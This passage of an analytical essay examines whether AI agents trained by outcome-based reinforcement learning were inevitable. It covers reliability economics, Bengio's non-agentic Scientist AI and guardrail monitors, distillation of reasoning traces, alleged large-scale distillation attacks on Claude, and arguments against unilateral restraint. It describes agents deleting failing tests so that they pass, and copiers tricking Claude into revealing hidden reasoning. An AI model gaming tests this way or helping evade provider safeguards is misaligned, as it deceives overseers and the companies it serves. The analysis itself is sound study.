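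METR also answers the complaint about 50% success. It finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher reliability, though it would need many more short tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately. On Ord's model, the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. That delay is nearly four years if horizons double every seven months, or about two years if they double every four. The real delay may be longer, given Opus 4.5's low ratio.

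The reply is convincing for software that automatic tests can check. In OpenAI's figures, success rates on real research tasks also roughly doubled or better in seven months. But a rate that rose from 23% to 46% can't double twice more, and the last few failures may come from the kinds of work where training has had the least success. Nobody has shown that agents that reliably repair programs will also become reliable at choosing a research direction or running a business. All this evidence is consistent with a long period in which agents write much of the code but make few of the decisions.

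### When an unreliable agent is still worth using

A buyer may not need high reliability. Suppose a person could do a task in H hours, and would spend c hours instructing an agent and checking its work. If a failure costs nothing beyond that time, delegating saves time on average when the agent's chance of success, p, satisfies

p > c/H.

Suppose a payroll repair would take a programmer six hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result would take her one. The agent needs to succeed more than 17% of the time to save her time on average, so an agent with a 35% success rate is worth trying. If explaining the repair and checking it properly takes three hours, the agent needs to succeed more than half the time, and the programmer should do the work herself.

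This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents that fail so often. Their median daily use in October 2026 would have cost $2,400 at list prices. In a survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep coding agents for three months. When a separate question asked about headcount instead, the median answer was 40%. These researchers are experts at a company that sells agents, and they can easily test much of their work. An ordinary company may need to be far more careful. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that another record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade businesses to hand over control.

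Unreliability therefore limits how quickly companies delegate work to agents, which tasks they delegate and how closely they supervise the work. It is a much weaker reason for developers to stop training models to act. Anthropic released computer use while it still failed most of the tasks on OSWorld, and the laboratories kept investing through years of disappointing agents.

Failure can even make further training more valuable. If the success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of completing a 1,000-step task rises from almost zero to 37%. A developer whose agent nearly works therefore has a strong reason to keep training it. This may be difficult, because on very long tasks every attempt in a group will often fail and the model will learn nothing, but developers can train on shorter tasks first or reward intermediate steps.

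Developers would have a better reason to stop if extra training no longer improved agents enough to pay for itself. Evidence up to November 2026 suggests that it still pays for itself in software, but the evidence is much less clear in other fields. Slow progress could also make an agreement to pause more likely, because a laboratory that expected reliable agents to take another ten years would risk less by pausing for a year than one that expected its rivals to succeed within months.

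## Whether non-agentic systems could have competed

Agents fail often enough that a system that never acts on its own could compete with them. If such a system could do nearly the same work at a similar price, developers wouldn't need outcome-based reinforcement learning, and customers would have little reason to pay for autonomy. Gwern's proof allows for this, because the best agent might be only slightly better than the best tool.

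### Many calls to a simple model

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* expresses the hope that developers would get more out of pure language models by building better software around them. It calls the result a compositional AI system, meaning any software that uses a model to achieve much more than the model could by itself. Web search is a simple example. A more complex one is a "tree of thought", where the software explores several lines of reasoning and drops the bad ones.

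To repair the payroll program, the software would ask the model for one small step at a time, check it, and ask again if it was wrong. Take the earlier 20-step repair, in which the model gets each step right half the time. With up to ten tries per step, the chance of completing all 20 is

(1 − 0.5¹⁰)²⁰ ≈ 0.98.

The average step needs about two tries, so the repair takes roughly 40 calls instead of 20. That is very little compute, but retrying this way requires a check for every step. If the only check comes from the tests at the end, the system again needs about a million complete attempts per success. Retrying also doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

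The composed systems that people built around early models, such as AutoGPT and StackBlitz's first app builder, did badly. Genewein and colleagues list some later successes, including a system that evolves faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and another that runs tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for drugs. These show that composed systems can do valuable work, especially where software can score the results. They are weaker evidence of what pure prediction can do, because the models inside them may have been trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning.

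Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a composed system that costs 100 times as much as an agent would reach the agent's current price in two to three years. But agents get cheaper too, so a buyer choosing between them might still face a hundredfold difference. The falling price matters more to someone who has already ruled out agents and wants to know how long they must wait to afford a given ability.

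Seth replied to the post that a prompt can turn a clever model into an agent. This applies even more strongly to a composed system, because the loop already exists. A developer only has to replace "list the likely causes of this error" with "choose the next command" and let the software run the command. If developers had given up outcome-based reinforcement learning, they might therefore still have built agents, but safer ones, because the goal would be in a prompt that people could read and change, and no training would have rewarded the model for reaching it.

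The post's author later conceded that he was perhaps "overly optimistic" about how much economic activity would go into improving systems without improving the models inside them.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants to change what the model learns in the first place. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability of Y by averaging over the theories:

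P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data).

The system gives more weight to theories that are simple and predict the data well. Suppose it gives a 70% probability to a rounding error in the payroll program and 30% to an outdated tax table. Updating the table has a 90% chance of making the tests pass if the table is at fault and a 10% chance if it isn't. The system therefore reports a 34% chance that the update would make the tests pass (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34), and the programmer decides whether to try it.

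Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another. Their Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its only action is to output a probability, and it is trained toward a single correct answer to each question, which leaves no room for a preference. By contrast, they say, a classifier that gives one category double weight already has a preference of sorts.

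Like the proposed Scientist AI, a pretrained language model has no built-in preference about the world, but it learns to write what people would write, including lies and pleas not to be switched off. Scientist AI would instead treat "someone wrote that X" as the observed fact and infer whether X is true, so it could learn from a liar's text without learning to lie.

### How agency could return

The easiest way to turn Scientist AI into an agent is to ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say preventing it will take laws and security measures as well as technical safeguards.

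Predictions can also influence the world without anyone acting on instructions. Publishing an election forecast might change the result, and if two forecasts would each come true once published, something has to choose between them. The 2025 proposal avoids this by setting its questions in an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the choice to ordinary software with explicit rules that people can audit.

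Their main safeguard is a rule that the consequences of a deployed prediction may not influence which version of the predictor the training selects. Even choosing between two saved versions by how well they performed in use would break this rule. Developers may record what happened and add it to the data for a later training run, but only as more evidence for the predictor to explain.

A dangerous predictor could still arise by accident, and the paper's central theorem limits the probability of this:

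P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 0.1%. The proof is short, but showing that C and R are small is hard. Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. A search could show that R is large by finding enough dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R is small.

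Bengio and colleagues illustrate the argument with a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 users might require the predictor to miss the danger in 100 replies to each. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They warn that this is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence matters because a predictor that misunderstood one form of manipulation could miss it in every conversation, and the true share might then be much closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

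### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports $30 million in launch funding and a staff of just over a dozen researchers, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (2026) puts the funding at $40 million. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components.

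By November 2026 LawZero had published a good deal of theory, but it didn't expect to demonstrate its first working products until 2027. The 2026 paper lists requirements for a system that separates facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm for it. The paper's claims about accuracy apply only with enough data and computing power. So nobody can yet say how Scientist AI's performance or cost compares with an agent's.

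Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that agents would outcompete a non-agentic predictor. Ordinary software could search databases or run code for the predictor, which would use the results as evidence. This answer works well for gathering information but is less convincing for long repairs, because the rule against learning from consequences excludes the training that laboratories used to make agents better at them. Adding records of failed repairs to the next dataset might help, much as retraining on corrections kept Stephane Ross's kart network on the road, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

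LawZero's first product will be a guardrail for other companies' agents, such as Claude, rather than a rival to them. It will estimate how likely an action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. In the 2026 paper's version, which covers the release of predictions, the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without the release:

log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) ≥ α.

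The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. Doubling a risk from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.70, and doubling it from 0.01% to 0.02% raises them by about 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 would block both predictions, unless the designers had also set a floor below which the guardrail ignores differences in risk. A strict guardrail could therefore block a lot of harmless work.

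A Scientist AI guardrail could also be expensive to run. Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If checking an action takes as much computing power as choosing it, the guardrail doubles the running cost. Companies might still pay for it, because it would let them trust agents with more. In that case, Scientist AI's first commercial success would increase demand for agents.

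### Narrow models and assistants

Narrow scientific models already compete well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that smaller models are outperforming larger ones in molecular biology. Its example is MSAPairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters that beat the previous leading methods. It is about one-seventieth the size of the 8-billion-parameter model in most of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, itself small by commercial standards. But a protein model can't repair payroll software or decide which protein is worth studying. It replaces an agent at one step of a project, and an agent can also use it as a tool.

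An assistant that leaves decisions to people is a more general alternative, and its main drawback is the time it takes them. Suppose an assistant cuts the payroll repair from six hours of a programmer's work to three. An agent takes one hour of her time for instructions and checking, but it succeeds only 35% of the time, and after a failure she does the repair alone. With the agent she therefore spends an average of 1 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.9 hours, much more than the three she spends with the assistant. The agent would need to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to save her more time than the assistant does.

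However, if she tries the agent first and uses the assistant when the agent fails, she spends an average of 1 + 0.65 × 3 = 2.95 hours, slightly less than with the assistant alone. People can therefore still want an unreliable agent even when a good assistant saves more time.

### Prediction inside the agent

The computer scientist Boaz Barak questions whether tools and agents compete. He accepts that people will build useful agents and doesn't think humans must always stay in the loop. But he argues that training on static data is hard to beat for turning computing power into intelligence. In his view, an agent is mostly a large predictor, which he calls an "intelligence forklift", with a light adapter on top. He put the predictor's share of the computing power at 99.9% for models like GPT-3.5.

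Barak's description still fitted R1-Zero fairly well, but two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning would cut the predictor's share of computing power to about 21%. Computing power is also a poor measure of what each stage contributes, since Zhang and colleagues nearly doubled a base model's score by replacing about 4% of its tokens.

If Barak is right, a laboratory could train excellent predictors without making them agents, but anyone who obtained one could turn it into an agent by adding the light adapter. His argument therefore weakens the claim that intelligence requires agency, but it also suggests that agents would be harder to prevent.

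### Technical limits or a lack of money?

A fair comparison would start with a single pretrained model. One team would use outcome-based reinforcement learning to turn it into an agent, and another would build the best non-agentic system it could with the same budget. The result to compare is

cost per accepted result = (computing + human time) / (share of results accepted).

AstaBench, a benchmark for scientific agents described in Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026), would be a reasonable way to compare non-agentic systems with agents. It covers literature search, coding, data analysis and whole research projects. A non-agentic system might match agents at literature search but fall far behind on whole projects, which would show where the value premise holds.

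Without such a test, the evidence is the lack of a strong non-agentic rival, and its strength depends on the system. Composed systems were cheap to try and companies had strong reasons to make them work, so their early failures are decent evidence of a technical limit, at least with 2023 models. Later pretrained models might do much better, but laboratories that could add reinforcement learning had little reason to find out.

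Scientist AI has never had a comparable trial. LawZero's $40 million would cover about five hours of the computing that Anthropic has committed to pay for in the year to September 2027. Bengio told The Guardian, as relayed by TRT World, that the aim is to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or laboratories to fund it at the scale of leading models. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he accepts that most leading laboratories are still betting on agents, under pressure to make immediate profits and cut costs. The absence of a powerful Scientist AI is therefore almost no evidence that one is impossible, and none that one would work.

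Customers who wanted software repaired in 2025 couldn't wait to find out whether non-agentic systems could compete. The capability and value premises therefore hold for the choices companies faced, though they might have failed if someone had funded large-scale non-agentic research several years earlier. A non-agentic system could matter even if it were less capable than agents. Bengio and colleagues hope that if people can get many of AI's benefits safely, governments will find it easier to agree on restricting the dangerous kinds.

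## Copying reasoning by fine-tuning on reinforcement-learned traces

A company can build a strong reasoning model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a model that someone else has already rewarded for reaching results. This matters for the spread premise because a developer can get much of what reinforcement learning produces without doing any itself.

### How distillation works

Distillation takes three steps:

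1. A teacher, which is a model already trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning, makes several attempts at each problem. The developer records the full text of each attempt, known as a trace.
2. A checker throws out the traces that end in a wrong answer.
3. The developer fine-tunes a second model, the student, to predict the remaining traces one token at a time.

*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trains the student with the pretraining loss, but places a problem before the text the student learns to predict. Suppose a teacher makes 16 attempts to repair the payroll program, and four pass the tests. The student learns to predict those four repairs. During training, it never attempts the repair itself, and nobody scores anything it writes.

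Rewards still affect the student indirectly, because they shaped the teacher and because the checker picks the traces. If the student had made the 16 attempts itself and then trained on its own successes, the procedure would be a simple form of outcome-based reinforcement learning.

Some newer methods sit between the two. Lambert's *Lecture 5* describes how Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash in 2025. The company trained a specialist teacher for each of several fields, such as mathematics and search, then had the student write its own text while the teachers supplied a reward for every token. The student was rewarded for writing what a teacher would write, whether or not it finished the task.

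### DeepSeek's comparison

DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct reasoning traces from an intermediate version of R1 and added about 200,000 samples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. Based on the averages in *DeepSeek-R1*, the full set contained about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the number used to pretrain the base model.

The company then fine-tuned one copy of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the 800,000 samples. It trained the other copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems.

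| Test (one attempt per problem) | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (school mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model outscored the one trained by reinforcement learning on every test, by more than 25 points on the AIME. But the comparison doesn't count the resources used to train the teacher, which had 671 billion parameters and had already been through reinforcement learning. It shows that a small model does better by copying a much stronger one than by doing its own reinforcement learning, not that imitation beats reinforcement learning in general. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning after distillation to raise the student's scores further, but left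 that to other researchers.

In the same year, the s1 project, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, used only 1,000 reasoning traces. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites it as evidence that 1,000 high-quality traces can drastically improve a model's performance in mathematics. A thousand worked solutions can't contain much mathematics, so they probably taught the model to use knowledge it already had.

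### Traces of tool use

DeepSeek's samples were nearly all single question-and-answer exchanges, so its student models learned only to reason in text. By 2026, open projects were distilling agents, whose traces contain commands and their outputs as well as reasoning. A student trained on these traces also learns to predict the next command.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares ways of building a dataset of traces for fine-tuning. For each method, it fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 traces, then tests the model on software repairs and command-line work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses about 430,000 traces of software engineering, search, office work and other tasks. Most of them come from GLM-5.2, a model made by the Chinese company Zhipu.

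*Priming Base Models* treats imitation as preparation for further training, which may be distillation's most important role in the inevitability argument. If training on copied traces raises a model's success rate on a long repair from almost zero to 5%, a group of 16 attempts will usually include at least one success, which reinforcement learning needs to improve the model further.

### Skill or style?

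A student might learn to sound like a model that solves problems without learning to solve them. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports a clear case of copied style. Before fine-tuning, the student, Qwen3-8B, backtracked in every chemistry trace, about 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. After fine-tuning on 40,000 traces from Kimi K3, which backtracked only 0.23 times per 1,000 tokens, the student's rate fell to 0.27. Kimi K3 had seen the correct answers and been instructed to be concise, which may explain why its traces were so direct.

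*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises studies in which a trace's logical structure mattered more than its correctness, and in which models learned from demonstrations containing factual errors. Even if students learn only a style of reasoning from such traces, that style can also be a skill. Knowing when to check, for example, is part of being good at mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues' base model lacked it.

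Some evidence suggests that students learn more than this. Yue and colleagues' distilled model could solve a wider range of problems than its base model, and *NaturalThoughts* argues that a teacher's traces can add new building blocks of reasoning. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) proposes a way to separate what the student learned from what it already knew. If the teacher gives a step a much higher probability than the student did before fine-tuning, the step probably came from the teacher. This method works well for single steps, but a student could combine familiar steps into a plan it would never have found before.

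I think the R1 results outside the main training subjects are encouraging but weak. Only about 1.3% of DeepSeek's samples were science problems, yet the distilled model beat the directly trained one on science questions by 7 points. Both models had learned a lot of science in pretraining, so the distilled model may just have become better at using it. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic makes the stronger claim that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This claim comes from Anthropic's own research, and the company has a commercial interest in making copying look dangerous.

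Students can also fail the way Stephane Ross's kart network did. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection* points out that when a teacher reasons in an unfamiliar style, the student's small departures from it add up over a long trace, until the student is in a situation its training never covered. One remedy is to pick traces that the student could plausibly have written. Traces in which the teacher makes a mistake and recovers should also help, as corrections helped Ross's network.

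### Persistence and cheating

If persistence consists of habits such as retrying and looking for another route, a student should learn it from traces that contain those habits. The chemistry experiment suggests that persistence can also disappear when the traces lack them. Developers therefore have some control over it through their choice of traces. It is harder to say whether a student also learns a goal. The argument that rewarding results creates goals doesn't apply directly to the student, but the student learns to predict a system that may well have had a goal.

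Cheating can get through the filter. If the agent deletes a failing payroll test, all the remaining tests pass, so a filter based only on test results will keep the trace. Suppose the teacher does this in 2% of its attempts and always passes, while its honest attempts pass 40% of the time. Cheating then makes up nearly 5% of the surviving traces, and a student that predicts them well will cheat about that often on similar tasks.

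Distillation makes this selection only once. If the student then made its own attempts and the developer filtered them in the same way, the share would rise to about 11%. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection thousands of times, so copying is less likely than reinforcement learning to turn a rare cheat into a common one. But if the teacher already cheats often, the student will learn to cheat too. The developer can search the fixed set of traces for deleted tests before training begins. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* mentions a broader version of this risk, called teacher hacking, in which a student overfits to its teacher's particular flaws.

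Good behaviour may be harder to copy than ability. Anthropic says the safeguards that stop people from misusing Claude do not transfer to models distilled from it without permission. This is plausible because some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests, and someone copying the model for its useful answers has no reason to collect refusals.

### Avoiding the method but getting the effects

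A developer that refused to use outcome-based reinforcement learning could still end up with much of what that training produces, even by accident. DeepSeek found that its web crawl contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and acknowledged that its base model may have learned from them indirectly. Anyone who now pretrains on the open web would have to filter out reasoning traces to be sure of not training on them.

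The same fact raises the question of whether R1-Zero learned to reason from reward or from examples in its training data. DeepSeek tested this by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 came out. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce reasoning without a reasoning model to copy, though this model scored far below R1.

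Distillation also gives a few developers more influence than the spread premise suggests. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* describes the teacher as a ceiling on the student's performance, and DeepSeek concluded that going further may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. If the laboratories that train the best teachers had stopped, other developers would have had no better models to copy. They could still have trained their own teachers, as DeepSeek did, but this is slower and more expensive. Restraint by the leading laboratories might therefore have delayed more capable models, even if it couldn't have kept the method from anyone.

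### Complaints of large-scale copying

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models soon after R1 appeared, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter, which describes a shift from extracting reasoning to longer pipelines that also generate and clean data.

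Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, mostly to copy its coding, tool use and agentic reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Some of the activity went beyond distillation. DeepSeek, for example, had Claude grade answers to use the grades as rewards in its own reinforcement learning.

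In September Anthropic reported much larger numbers, attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. It said Alibaba had used a fixed prompt to make Claude write out its reasoning and had trained three generations of Qwen models on the results. It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude and saving the replies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax as the other accused companies. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the FBI and two other US agencies had named six Chinese companies two days before Anthropic's report, and five of them are also on Anthropic's list.

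It is reasonable to believe that large-scale copying took place. Anthropic says it traced accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and, in some cases, details matching named staff, and other companies saw the same activity. But the figures are Anthropic's own, and the three companies it accused in February had not responded publicly when Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats* appeared. Mint notes that American firms commonly use the same technique to train cheaper models, though Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to train a rival.

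It is much less clear how much the copying helped. Alibaba's alleged exchanges outnumber DeepSeek's 800,000 samples by nearly 190 to 1, so there was ample data if even a small fraction was usable. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure what distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic has argued that distillation explains a significant part of these laboratories' progress, and that export controls on chips therefore work better than they seem to. Anthropic has long supported those controls, and the exchange counts don't prove its argument.

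### Can a developer hide its traces?

Anthropic's countermeasures include software that detects suspicious patterns of requests, stricter checks on new accounts and sharing evidence with other companies. It also withholds Claude's raw reasoning and returns a reference code instead. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the code, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn the code back into text. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Banning accounts has also had limited success. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second. Copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct attacks, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*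 (Martindale, 2026).

Even if a provider hid all of an agent's reasoning, copiers could still see its actions and train on them. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that a student model trained on full traces completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a test of website use, while one trained without the teacher's reasoning completed 33.6%. Cutting each passage of reasoning to 250 characters lowered the score further, to 26.8%, perhaps because the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought. A provider might therefore hinder copiers more by showing fragments of reasoning than by showing none, but copiers who noticed could delete the fragments.

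Developers copying a model whose reasoning traces are hidden could also try to reconstruct them. *TraceForge* (2026) cites an earlier method whose invented traces trained student models better than answers alone did, and sometimes better than the original traces did, though the results were weaker for coding. But *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which reasoning written to fit a known answer made distillation worse. Hiding traces probably makes copying less effective without preventing it.

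Restricting access to the model seems to work better. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public, though it could have missed some. But a company that makes its money by selling agents loses sales when it restricts access. A customer's computer has to receive an agent's commands to run them, so every sale of a capable agent also gives the buyer traces that can be used to train another.

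## The open release of DeepSeek-R1 and the case against unilateral restraint

When DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, it published the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller distilled models. The MIT licence lets anyone run, modify and sell them, and DeepSeek also allowed people to train other models on R1's answers. A paper described the algorithm, the rewards and the order of the training stages. DeepSeek did not release its training code or training data, including the samples it used for distillation.

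A developer can't recall weights that other people have copied, or make those people keep the model's safeguards. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's safety protections.

### What R1 cost and who could copy it

In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of turning its base model into R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Training the base model had cost about $5.6 million at the same rate. Neither figure includes salaries or the experiments before the final runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI laboratories spend most of their computing budget on experiments, and considers many claims about R1's cheapness overstated. The missing costs matter most to a company that wants to lead, because it has to find out what works, while a company copying a published method can skip many of the failed experiments.

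Within a week of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley had reproduced the method on a small scale, using about $30 of computing to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to search for solutions in a number game and check them. Hugging Face started a project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. In March the DAPO project trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model to score 50% on the 2024 AIME, slightly above DeepSeek's result with the same base model, and published its code and data.

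R1 scored nearly 30 points higher, so these projects had copied its method without matching its performance. Pan's team and the DAPO project started from base models that Alibaba had released for free. Their results are strong evidence that outcome-based reinforcement learning is cheap to copy, but they don't make pretraining cheaper.

R1's release also did more to spread reasoning models than agents. R1 couldn't use tools, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. That is probably an exaggeration, but the paper contrasts R1 with two open models from mid-2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

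### The futility argument

R1 gave new force to an argument against holding back alone:

1. The method is public, and nobody can withdraw it.
2. Other developers can afford it, and some of them will use it.
3. A developer that abstains therefore prevents nothing.
4. It also loses customers, researchers and influence over how others build the technology.

So abstaining has a cost and no benefit. The argument supports the spread premise, and with it the claim of conditional inevitability.

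People in government were arguing against unilateral restraint within days of R1's release. On 27 January 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed Donald Trump had been right to rescind Joe Biden's executive order on AI, because the order had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. In May Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, since China might carry on. OpenAI made a similar argument in a March letter to the White House. The company warned that R1 showed America's lead was narrowing, and that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones couldn't.

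Sacks and OpenAI applied the argument against unilateral restraint too broadly. Biden's order mostly required reports and tests, and copyright law restricts what developers may copy. Neither would have stopped anyone from building reasoning models, so the fact that others will build them is a weak objection to either.

R1 is excellent evidence for the first step and decent evidence for the second. The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because a developer that can't prevent something may still delay it.

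### How much delay abstaining buys

Suppose the first developer would reach some ability at time t₁ and the second at t₂. If the first abstains, the ability arrives late by

t₂ − t₁.

If all the leading developers abstain, the delay is

(t_F − t₁) + L,

where t_F is when the fastest follower would have arrived with the leaders still at work, and L is the extra time it needs because it has no leaders to learn from.

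A leading developer that holds back alone delays progress very little. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released o1. By mid-2026 the gap between leaders was no larger. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) lists release dates 30 days apart for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were about equally capable, either company could have delayed that level of ability by roughly a month.

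The fastest followers are mostly Chinese companies that release their weights, and they have become quicker. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, whereas R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, arrived four months after o1-preview.

Several organisations have since estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates based on different tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking skills. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed only DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields.

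| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, general ability | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
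| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

These figures measure the backward lag, which is how long ago the leaders had the ability that followers have now. The delay depends on the forward lag, which is how long followers will take to reach the leaders' current ability. If the gap is Δ points on some scale, the backward lag is Δ/g_L and the forward lag is Δ/g_F, where g_L and g_F are the leaders' and followers' rates of progress. The forward lag is therefore longer than the backward lag when followers improve more slowly than the leaders.

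scaling01 estimates the forward lag using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On its current trend, Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after that model's release in April 2026. Zhipu would take about 8.8 months, and a single trend for all the Chinese laboratories gives 11. These are extrapolations from a small number of models, and scaling01 had to convert Mythos Preview's score from a different scale.

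Epoch AI similarly puts the average gap at 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. I therefore guess that if every leading American laboratory had abstained in early 2026, the delay would have been eight or nine months, before adding L. If Google or xAI had carried on, the delay would have been shorter.

### Learning from the leaders

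L could be large. Suppose a follower needs eight months to reach the leaders' level but would progress only half as fast without them. It would then need 16 months, and L would be the difference, eight months.

Leaders help followers in two main ways. Followers can train their models on a leader's outputs, and Epoch AI cautiously estimates that this method, called distillation, lets a company reach similar ability with several times less computing power. A leader's success also shows other laboratories that the goal is possible and worth the effort. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several laboratories followed o1 within months.

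The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, contributed at most a relatively small amount to Kimi K3, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training environments. Even if this is right, Moonshot was scaling up known methods, several of which the leading labs had demonstrated first.

Nobody has measured L, but the evidence makes it implausible that L is zero. The most valuable demonstration of outcome-based reinforcement learning has already happened, and OpenAI can't undo it, because other laboratories know that o1 worked. The reply is much stronger for methods that no one has yet shown to work, because a leader could keep both the result and the method to itself.

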